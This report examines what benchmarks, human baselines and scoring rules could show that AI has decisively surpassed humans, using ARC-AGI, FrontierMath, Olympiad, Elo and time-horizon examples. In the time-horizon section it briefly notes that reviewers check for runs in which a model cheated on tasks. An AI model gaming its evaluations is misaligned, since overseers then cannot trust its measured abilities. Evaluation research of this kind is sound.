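# Which benchmarks should count as evidence that AI has decisively surpassed humans

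## What a decisive advance over humans would mean

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems with each other or with people. The tasks may be exam questions, programming jobs, visual puzzles or video games. A comparison with people needs a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. A system is superhuman at a task if it outperforms the best people, and a claim that it does so is incomplete without the cost and the time allowed.

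Researchers have often used "superhuman" more loosely, for any system that scores above a benchmark's baseline. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a critique of tests of language understanding, lists faults in the data, measures and methods that either favoured the systems or made the comparison unfair. According to the critique, there was no real evidence that the language models of the time were superhuman, though without properly run comparisons there was also no evidence that people were still ahead.

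A sound human baseline requires careful testing and detailed reporting. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving people the same tasks, instructions, response format and access to tools as the system. The sample would be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and the system's result would be the percentage of that sample it outperforms. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of AI models, calls for reports to include the number of participants, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, the conditions they worked under and the uncertainty in their scores.

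Even a baseline that meets all these requirements describes only the people in it. Burnell and colleagues warn that no practical sample is likely to capture the full scope of human ability, so even a score in the sample's 99th percentile needs further scrutiny. They considered a stricter rule, that a system must match the sample's best scorer, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

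### Better than which humans

"Better than humans" can mean better than the average person, better than the average expert, better than the best individual, or better than all the specialists in a field working together for years. The gaps between these can be enormous. For years researchers reported the results of game-playing programs on Atari video games on a scale where a random player gets 0% and a human baseline gets 100%:

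normalised score = 100% × (system's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

The human baseline in the formula was roughly a beginner. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) put the human world records on the same scale and reported a median of about 4,400%. Rainbow, a leading program of the period, had a median of 200%, which is twice the baseline player's score but less than a twentieth of the median record.

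ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual logic puzzles that most people find easy, is a milder case. Workers hired online average roughly 64% on its evaluation puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every one. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on a separate set of 100 puzzles (ARC Prize, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024). The sets differ somewhat, so the comparison is rough, but o3 scored above the online workers' average and below both people who tried the private puzzles.

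Some researchers use a graded scale instead of a single word. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed "Levels of AGI" in *Position*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Above the first level, they rank systems by percentile only against adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing compares the system with literate, fluent adults. They rate narrow systems, built for one kind of task, separately from general ones.

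| Level | Threshold | Narrow systems that Morris and colleagues placed there |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a simple rule-based program |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) |
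| 5, Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), AlphaZero and Stockfish (board games) |

In 2023, "Levels of AGI" listed general systems, such as ChatGPT and its rivals, only at level 1. It placed Deep Blue, which defeated the world chess champion in 1997, at level 4, one below the top, because that level allows for some people who are better than the machine. Its threshold is the 99th percentile of skilled people, which in a field of ten thousand leaves a hundred ahead. Level 5 requires a system to outperform every person individually, but any margin is enough, whereas chess ratings also measure the size of a lead.

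OpenAI has shown employees a five-tier scale that runs from chatbots to AI that can do the work of an entire organisation (Fortune, 2024). Matching an organisation is harder than matching an individual, but most organisations do work that other organisations also do, so a system could reach the fifth tier without doing anything beyond what people can do.

The word "superintelligence" has the same problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it by comparison with the best human brains. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, compare it with whole research fields. Their superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and it does so in virtually every domain and in a tenth of the time or less. They limit the experts to the technology of 2010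 because better tools make people more capable, so the human standard would otherwise keep rising. At the extreme, people could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem. The threshold is clear enough, but it can't be used as a test because nobody can assemble the experts and wait ten years.

### What the win cost

The o3 result is also the standard example of a second axis, effort. To reach 87.5%, the model attempted each puzzle 1,024 times and generated 5.7 billion tokens (fragments of words) across the whole set. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

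The model's cost is less certain because OpenAI had not released its computing costs. The foundation first estimated about $3,400 a puzzle. Sherwood News later reported that the cost might be as high as $30,000, based on the prices of a more expensive model. The foundation's current estimate, which uses a different price list, is $4,560, or about 900 times what a person charged. With six attempts per puzzle instead of 1,024, the same model scored 75.7% at $26 a puzzle.

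An expensive win still establishes that a machine can do the task, but it leaves open whether the machine is better than people with the same budget. Between them, two careful testers solved every private puzzle, and a small team with $4,560 to spend on each one would presumably do as well. The foundation has since required every reported score to include cost.

Costs also go out of date faster than almost anything else in a claim of this kind. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 75% on ARC-AGI-1 for about $0.49 a puzzle, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post, so a machine was by then cheaper than a person at that level of accuracy. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 97.5% the following July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The benchmark is close to saturation, which means the best systems score so near the maximum that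 it no longer separates them.

If people have failed at a task altogether, such as a problem a field has spent decades on without solving, there is no human price to compare with the machine's. A high price does not make the machine's solution less of an advance, though it does limit how often anyone can repeat it.

### Faster, more numerous or better

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three ways an intellect could exceed ours. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent, as Pablo and Leo summarise it in *Quality superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the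 chapter, compares these to the ways a baker can improve, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

The three forms of superintelligence suit different tasks. A collective does well on tasks that split into parts its members can do in parallel, though communication between them adds overhead. Speed helps even when each step depends on the one before. Quality matters for tasks that people cannot do in practice, just as other animals cannot do most human intellectual work. Bostrom called the tasks that a form can do by itself its direct reach. He thought all three had the same indirect reach, since any one of them could eventually build the others.

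Much of the disagreement about routine work is over whether advantages in speed and number are enough. Suppose a system finishes in an hour a programming job that takes a competent engineer a week, and its owner can run ten thousand copies. One camp holds that this is enough, because a mind running a thousand times faster gets a thousand years of thought into every calendar year, which would leave few problems unsolved. The opposing view appears in an early *FAQ* on superintelligence, which observes that no amount of acceleration would make a dog's brain equivalent to a human one, and that some people suspect there could be a similar gap between humans and a more capable mind.

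Both positions may be right about different problems. A benchmark of routine jobs cannot settle the matter, however, because people already complete every task on it, and a merely fast system and a qualitatively better one would both score near the top. Their scores would differ, if at all, on tasks that people have tried and failed to complete. A very fast system might succeed on those too. If it did, its speed would have let it do something people could not, and it would deserve the same credit as a system that succeeded through deeper insight.

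### When a result counts as evidence

In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpoge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had completed with the company's model Claude. Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that this would be a strange kind of superintelligence, since AI still could not drive fully autonomously, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reported the exchange and added that researchers have no agreed threshold for superintelligence.

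Probability theory has a rule for how far a result should move a judge. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. By Bayes' theorem,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(result | claim true) / P(result | claim false)

The prior odds are the judge's odds before seeing the result, and the posterior odds are the odds the judge should hold afterwards. If the result was likely whether or not the claim is true, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so their ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change, however impressive the result looks. A result is strong evidence only if it would be surprising if the claim were false.

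Most of the practical work is finding explanations for a system's score other than a decisive advance over humans. The baseline may have been weak, or the tasks may have required only patient use of known methods. The developer may have run the system many times and published only the best run. The answers may also have been in the training data, a problem known as contamination.

An exam result that is good evidence of a person's ability can be poor evidence of a machine's, as with the legal exams that OpenAI's GPT-4 passed in 2023. A person who passes the bar exam can probably learn to practise law, because among people the two abilities go together. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out that nobody has established this link for a language model, which may well pass without being able to practise.

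The same formula applies to failures, which helps clarify the dispute over the Riemann hypothesis. An inability to drive would be strong evidence against the claim that AI is superhuman at practically everything (some of LeCun's critics answered that driverless taxis already carry customers), but almost no evidence against the claim that AI is superhuman at proving theorems. The two men were largely arguing about different claims, and the ratio can't be calculated until someone specifies which one is being tested.

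Someone weighing several results can multiply their likelihood ratios only if the results are independent, both when the claim is true and when it is false. Ten benchmarks of similar exam questions usually share the same weaknesses, so together they deserve little more weight than one.

### The working definition

"Decisive advance" has no standard meaning, so this report uses its own working definition: a system has made a decisive advance over humans in a field if it repeatedly does what the best people, with years to try, have attempted and failed to do.

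The definition keeps Genewein and colleagues' standard of the best people working over a long period, but replaces their imaginary ten-year contest with attempts that took place. This makes the definition usable, but also makes it depend on the historical record, which is seldom complete. A problem may have stayed unsolved because only a few people looked at it occasionally, rather than because it is hard. The word "attempted" excludes problems that nobody had seriously tried to solve. The definition includes "repeatedly" because any one problem may be easier than its reputation suggests.

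The definition applies to one field at a time, so meeting it does not imply general superintelligence. It also excludes some very large changes. For example, a system that did all ordinary legal work at a thousandth of the present cost would upend the legal profession without meeting the definition.

Five questions follow for anyone judging a result:

- Whom did the system beat? An answer names the people, or the field, and says how long and how seriously they had tried.
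- On what? The claim reaches no further than the tasks, and it is weaker if the developer chose them after seeing which ones the system could do.
- At what cost? This includes the money, the time and the number of attempts, as well as any help from people along the way.
- How often? One success out of two problems and one out of two thousand are different findings. Burnell and colleagues note that the same system can give wildly different results on the same task from one run to the next.
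- Who checked? Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results. For work beyond human reach the difficulty is greater, because the checkers could not have produced the answer themselves, and *Evaluating AI Evaluation* found no entirely satisfactory method for a system that outperforms humanity's collective efforts.

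## Choosing the human standard and a scale that does not run out

Types of test differ in how results are checked and whether scores have a maximum. An exam has an answer key, a contest has opponents or judges, and an optimisation task has a program that measures how good each solution is. Exam scores cannot exceed 100%, but chess ratings and program speeds have no fixed upper limit.

### Exams and their ceilings

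Most benchmarks are exams, and AI systems now saturate them quickly. MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, came out in 2021, when the best models scored about 5%. Benjamin Skuse reports in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* that OpenAI's o1 had reached 94.8% by 2024. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, took about two years to saturate. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research organisation Epoch AI, considers that a good run.

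FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of more than 350 much harder mathematics problems, has followed the same course. When Skuse wrote in the spring of 2026, the best score was 50%, and the team behind the benchmark expected saturation in a year or two. In September, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest level, which means it missed one of the 43 problems.

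A saturated exam also can't show how far ahead of people a system is, because a system that could answer far harder questions would get the same 100%. Burnham still considers a benchmark useful even if systems saturate it on the day of its release, since it turns a vague impression of progress into a number. That number supports a claim about the questions in the exam, but not about harder ones.

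As with the Atari games and the ARC puzzles, the human score on an exam depends on who took it. On MATH, a computer science doctoral student scored about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. *Game2Player* (2026), a study of AI systems that play video games, takes its human score from 15 people recruited through advertisements. Each was new to the games and had at most ten minutes per attempt, and together they completed 51.8% of the tasks. They also had to play in real time, while the models could pause at every step. The paper describes the human scores as a reference for first-time play, not an upper limit.

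Exams also contain mistakes, which are harder to find when few people can check the answers. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems, so scores from before and after the correction are not strictly comparable.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions written by specialists in many subjects. Its organisers accepted only questions that leading models got wrong. This kept out easy questions, but it also favoured questions with a wrong official answer, because a model that answered one of those correctly would be marked wrong. In July 2025 the research laboratory FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had official answers that conflicted with published research. If so, someone who answered every one correctly would score about 71% on those questions. A system that scored 90%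 on them would be giving many of the same wrong answers, which would suggest that it had seen the official answers.

The ARC Prize Foundation found unusually clear evidence of contamination while testing Google's Gemini 3 on its ARC puzzles. The model receives each puzzle as a grid of numbers, with instructions that mention neither the benchmark nor the colour each number represents. Yet its reasoning described 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the benchmark's colour scheme. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation concludes that the model's training data contained many ARC puzzles.

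Keeping the test puzzles private does not fully solve this problem. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles of the same type, check the solutions with a program, train the model on the reasoning that succeeded, and repeat this millions of times. Little in the private set will then be new to the model, even though it has never seen those puzzles. The foundation believes this has happened, by accident or design, to both ARC-AGI-1 and its successor, ARC-AGI-2.

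Another objection is that a benchmark's name describes only what its creators hoped to measure. In 2024 *Nature* ran a headline saying that AI now beats humans at basic tasks, based on benchmarks with labels such as "reading comprehension". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* that beating people on a test named after an ability is different from beating them at the ability.

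Mitchell's reasons include contamination, training on similar questions, and shortcuts. One system that seemed to recognise malignant skin cancers in photographs relied partly on whether the picture included a ruler, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to have one. Her last reason, which applied to GPT-4's legal exams, is that a machine may pass a test without being able to do the work. These problems don't rule out a claim about the tasks in the test, but anyone who extends that claim to the ability named in the title has the burden of proof.

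### ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores

With ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation tried to build a test that AI systems could not beat by training on similar puzzles. It replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few controls, but gets no instructions and isn't told how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private and gives them different mechanics from the public ones.

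The score depends on how many actions a system takes. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a system that plays the games, gives the rule for each completed level as

level score = min(1.15, (human actions / system's actions)²)

A system that takes 40 actions where the human figure is 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 200 gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the last has five times the weight of the first. A system can earn up to 115% on a level by using fewer actions than people did, which can make up for a slow level elsewhere, but no game can score more than 100%. (The foundation's paper applies the cap before squaring, so its equation allows a larger bonus.)

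Squaring the ratio penalises trial and error. But as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, the score does not count thinking time or any computation between moves. A system can therefore analyse a single move for as long as its budget allows, while the human testers attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session.

A typical person would score well below 100%, although the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The human figure for each level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it, so people who got stuck don't affect it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI has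 an interest in a low human score, but a figure far below 100% is unsurprising given the scoring rule.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same private games. The difference came from the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a budget during a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses used. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it gets long.

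OpenAI had already shown why this matters with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The original setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the setup dropped the oldest parts too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

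Later models show the same gap. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported scores for three of them from the foundation's December results, which appear below GPT-6 Astra's earlier scores:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

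The Standard harness is better for comparing models, because they all play under the same conditions. Many reports instead compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this error and admits that the outlet made it too. The article also notes that Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort on the Standard harness.

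The Provider Adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people. Human players remember what they were thinking a move ago, and a person who lost that memory after every move would do badly too. However, ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human figure on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected humans to remain more efficient, even on games that AI could finish. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of its 55 games. The human testers earned about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

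Astra can therefore learn the rules of an unfamiliar small game in fewer moves than a typical member of the public who finishes it. The result cannot show that Astra has decisively surpassed humans, because at least two out of ten ordinary people finished every game on their first try. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that the games are fully predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 with tasks that require new ideas.

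Scores on the 25 public games are much weaker evidence. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho with a self-reported 100% in July 2026, but the foundation has published a program that also gets 100% by replaying human moves. In the foundation's tests, a harness that researchers had built around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

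### When experts can no longer mark the answers

Even a test with no maximum score needs someone to decide which answers are correct. David Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that this becomes impossible in many fields once a system surpasses the experts who grade it. He imagines researchers in 1970 who measure the progress of chess programs by asking grandmasters to grade the moves. The method would have worked for decades. But by the late 1990s the best programs were finding winning moves that grandmasters would have marked as mistakes, and ten years later the grades would have been meaningless.

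The same thing could happen in medicine. Suppose a system detects a cancer on a scan where no radiologist can see one. The patient is listed as healthy in the answer key, so the system's correct answer is scored as an error. Doctors might discover the cancer a year later, when the tumour becomes visible, but only if someone goes back to check. Treatment decisions are even harder to score, because doctors would reject a prescription that looked wrong to them and would never find out whether it would have worked.

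Measuring outcomes instead of opinions helps, but it can still hide how large an advantage is. Manheim accepts that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers because they have fewer accidents. But they obey the speed limit, so nobody knows whether they could drive much faster than people and still be safer.

The argument applies to marking by experts, and Manheim allows for exceptions. One is mathematics, where people can check a proof they could not have found. Another is competition. For example, chess programs can be ranked by their results against each other without anyone having to understand their moves.

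### Contests

Chess players have ratings on the Elo scale, which turns the difference between two players into a prediction. A win is worth one point and a draw half a point, and a player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

A person rated 2837, about the level of the world's best player, is 863 points below a program rated 3700. Dividing 863 by 400 gives about 2.16, and 10 to that power is about 144, so the person's expected score is 1/145 of a point per game. Over 100 games that comes to about 0.7 points, or one or two draws and no wins.

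The scale has no upper limit, and it can still rank programs after they have all surpassed the best humans. Its weakness in this example is that the best programs earn their ratings by playing other programs, while the best people earn theirs by playing other people. Few games link the two groups, so the 0.7 is an extrapolation. The programs are clearly stronger, but the exact size of their lead is uncertain.

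Most contests don't produce ratings of this kind. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives the world's best school-age mathematicians six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. In 2024 two Google systems solved four problems, enough for a silver medal, but people first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the system that solved three of them took up to three days. A year later, experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five within the time limit, working from the ordinary text. That was a gold-medal score, though several of the teenagers solved all six.

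Olympiad answers are written proofs, so it matters who marks them. In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks*, his May 2026 article for Epoch AI, Burnham treats the 2025 Olympiad as a model because the official judges marked the AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' work. They did mark Google DeepMind's entry, but OpenAI had three former medallists mark its proofs. By the summer of 2026, a medal-level score no longer required a leading company's resources. The Fields Model Initiative, a non-profit project in Austria, says in its press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* that its open-source model FM-Pochi-32B scored well enough on Olympiad problems for a bronze medal. The test was separate from the official competition.

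The 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) produced a stronger result. Teams of three university students had five hours to solve 12 problems by writing programs that passed hidden test cases. The best human team solved 11. OpenAI reported that its system solved all 12, and Google DeepMind reported that its system solved 10.

OpenAI's system did better than the best students in the world under the same time limit. As with an exam, though, a perfect score doesn't show how much harder the problems could have been before the system failed. The people who set the problems had also solved them all in advance. A contest like this can show that a system is faster or more reliable than the best contestants, but not that it can do something people have tried and failed to do for years.

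In a forecasting contest, nobody needs to know the answers in advance. Entrants give a probability for each event, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcome is known. A common rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 80% gets 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and the lowest average wins. The forecasting website Metaculus runs seasonal cups in which people and AI systems compete, and an AI has won one of them. A single win shows that it beat the people who entered that season, with some help from luck. A lead over the best forecasters across several seasons would be much stronger evidence.

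Researchers can measure persuasion in a similar way, by recording how many listeners change their minds or how much money they give. The listeners' responses determine the score, so they don't have to understand why an argument worked. The result again depends on which people the AI competes against, since a skilled debater may be a poor fundraiser.

### Tasks with no top score

In an optimisation task, a system has to find the best solution it can by some measure, such as the length of a delivery route. Nobody needs to know the best possible answer in advance, and a system that passes the human record can keep improving. Burnham recommends three benchmarks of this type.

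ALE-Bench uses problems from programming contests, such as planning deliveries or scheduling a factory, for which finding an exact solution is impractical. People have competed on the same problems, so a system's result can be placed in the human rankings. In AlgoTune, the system rewrites general-purpose numerical programs, and the score is how many times faster the new version runs. The human standard is code from widely used software libraries. The developers of those libraries also cared about reliability and breadth, and they may never have tried to make the code as fast as possible for the test inputs.

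In PostTrainBench, a system receives a language model that has had only its initial training and has ten hours on one graphics processor to improve it through further training. The developers' own finished versions of these models average 51.1% on the benchmark's tests. This is a demanding standard, because teams of specialists produced those versions with far more time and computing power. Epoch AI sees no reason to treat 51.1% as the endpoint. The score is still an average of exam results, though, so it cannot exceed 100%, and any faults in the exams affect it.

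The best-known record of this kind to be broken is in matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two four-by-four matrices in the usual way takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A four-by-four matrix can be treated as a two-by-two matrix of two-by-two blocks, so applying his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and improve programs, had found a method that takes 48 multiplications for four-by-four matrices of complex numbers.

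A method that Shmuel Winograd published in 1968 also needs 48 multiplications for this size, but it assumes that a × b equals b × a. This is true of numbers but not of matrices, so his method cannot be used on the blocks of a larger matrix. Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's methods can, so AlphaEvolve's small saving compounds as the matrices grow. A fair description of the record should therefore specify that the method works without that assumption.

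AlphaEvolve cut the number of multiplications from 49 to 48, about 2%, in a problem that specialists had studied for 56 years. Making a library program ten times faster would look far more impressive, but nobody might have tried to speed up that program before. The margin of a win is a poor guide to its importance unless we also know how much human effort went into the old record.

| Human standard | Effort behind it |
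|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, actions per level | The middle finisher among ten members of the public, on a first attempt |
| MATH, 40% and 90% | One doctoral student and one Olympiad medallist |
| IMO 2025 | The world's best school-age mathematicians, after years of training, in nine hours |
| ICPC 2025 | The best university teams, in five hours |
| AlgoTune, library code | Skilled programmers, who were not necessarily trying to maximise speed |
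| PostTrainBench, 51.1% | Specialist teams at the companies that built the models |
| 49 multiplications | Specialists in the field, from 1969 to 2025 |

Only the last row comes close to the working definition of a decisive advance, but one record is not enough because the definition requires repeated success. Google DeepMind reported trying AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems, matching the best known result on about 75% of them and improving on it for about 20%. People had put widely varying amounts of effort into those problems, so the 20% does not show the rate of decisive advances.

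### What to give up from the old recipe

According to Burnham, the traditional reasoning benchmark has four features. The tasks use only text, experts can do them within hours, the answers are easy to grade, and human experts outperform AI. He considers this combination obsolete and advises designers to give up at least one of the four.

The easiest option is to use tasks that don't rely on text. Burnham and his colleagues laid out the labelled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave AI systems the instruction manual and asked in which step each part was first used. The best models scored about 40%. The team had no formal human baseline, but its informal trials suggested people could do the task in well under half an hour.

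Another option is to use longer tasks, such as writing a compiler (software that turns a programmer's code into machine instructions) that works as well as those in common use. Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark has systems recreate existing programs without seeing their code, and its designers can make it harder by choosing larger programs. Tom Adamczewski, who built it, said on Epoch AI's podcast that many of the early tasks had become too easy before the benchmark was ready. How much success on such long tasks proves is a separate question, which also applies to time horizons, a measure based on how long a task takes a skilled person.

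Burnham suggests using the judges that professions already have for answers that are hard to grade. An AI system could submit work to a scientific conference, a law review or a short-story competition, as the Olympiad entrants did with their proofs. This gives a realistic human standard, but Manheim's argument fully applies. A panel can recognise work as good as the best it has seen, and may mark down anything it doesn't understand.

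The remaining option is to drop the assumption that human experts can do the tasks. Only this one of the four changes can produce evidence of a decisive advance, since the others make a test harder for machines while people can still pass it. One way to do this is to use optimisation tasks. Another is to use unsolved problems, as Epoch AI does in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer but whose solutions a program can check. Burnham concedes that such problems are difficult to devise and may not yield a simple percentage, but he expects each one to be valuable as a case study.

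## How much faster routine work shows

Much of the evidence that AI is changing work is about speed. A programmer finishes in a day what used to take a week, or a company produces twice as much code as it did a year earlier. Employers care a great deal about such gains, but they are weak evidence that a system has decisively surpassed people. The argument goes like this:

1. People already do the tasks. Routine work is work that somebody completes regularly with known methods.
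2. Ordinary tools also make work faster. A spreadsheet saves an accountant days of work, yet it does nothing that the accountant could not do by hand.
3. A speed-up is therefore likely whether or not the system exceeds human ability, so seeing one should barely change anyone's mind.

Bayes' theorem shows that faster routine work is only weak evidence of a decisive advance. Suppose a judge starts with a 20% probability (odds of 1 to 4) that a system has made such an advance in some field. The probabilities in this table are illustrative.

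| Result | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Judge's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work gets faster | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 22% |
| Routine work gets no faster | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 11% |
| The system solves a problem that specialists have long attacked | 0.5 | 0.02 | 25 | 86% |

For the speed-up, the posterior odds are 1/4 × 1.125, or about 0.28, which is a probability of 0.28 / 1.28, or 22%. For the solved problem, the odds are 1/4 × 25, or 6.25, which is a probability of 86%. A system that had made a decisive advance would be more likely to speed up routine work than to solve any particular famous problem, but the solution is much stronger evidence because a lesser system would hardly ever produce one. If the problem was easier than its reputation, and a lesser system's chance of solving it was 0.1 instead of 0.02,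 the judge ends at 56%.

The table also shows that a missing speed-up is stronger evidence against AI having decisively surpassed humans than a speed-up is evidence for it. It would be very odd if a system outclassed everyone in a field but could not help with the field's everyday work.

The 0.8 probability is the number most open to dispute. Few ordinary tools do a whole job by themselves, so the probability should be lower when the speed-up is larger and more complete.

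### Who has made the argument

Cole Wyeth made a similar argument in 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum with many discussions of AI. He accepted that language models could solve unfamiliar problems with standard methods, but denied that they could do novel research. "They have never done anything important," he wrote. The AI researcher Abram Demski quoted the claim, repeated a rumour that seemed to contradict it, and asked other users to confirm the rumour or offer other counterexamples.

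According to the rumour, a chemist couldn't get a step in a synthesis to work until a language model suggested a change. The chemist then reportedly searched for the idea and found it nowhere else. One user answered with a mathematics paper whose authors credited language models with a conjecture and a more elegant proof. Wyeth gave the paper little weight because the authors had already proved the result themselves. He asked whether they had used language models out of curiosity or because the models helped.

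Wyeth also said he would change his mind if AI proved an open conjecture that nobody had made up for the purpose, or if mathematicians who worked with AI out-competed those who worked alone. The second would be a kind of productivity result, but in research rather than routine work.

A critic in the same discussion argued that human insight is largely search. A mathematician thinks of five half-formed generalisations, rejects four, and finds something useful while failing with the fifth. If a model supplies the candidates and a person rejects the bad ones, they have produced the insight together. If the person got all the credit until the machine could do everything, the final step would look like a sudden leap.

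Wyeth's factual claim is now out of date. METR's *Q* (2026), a note from a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, counts three problems from well-known lists that people solved with AI in 2026. His proposed standard has held up better, since those solutions are the kind of evidence he asked for.

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Demski, Tsvi attacks an inference people often draw from routine tasks. As he reconstructs it, AI systems keep performing new tasks, so they will soon succeed at truly novel ones too, even if they do badly at those now. He asks what justifies the extrapolation. A trend across tasks that people already know how to do may continue into tasks that nobody knows how to do, but the trend alone doesn't show that it will.

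### Time horizons

The best-known trend of this kind is the time horizon, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. Length here means the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task as quickly as possible. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded.
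2. The model attempts each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in total. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated and correct the scores.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

The curve is a logistic function, which can be written as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

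where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 1/2. Horizons at higher success rates are shorter. If b were 1, for example, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon.

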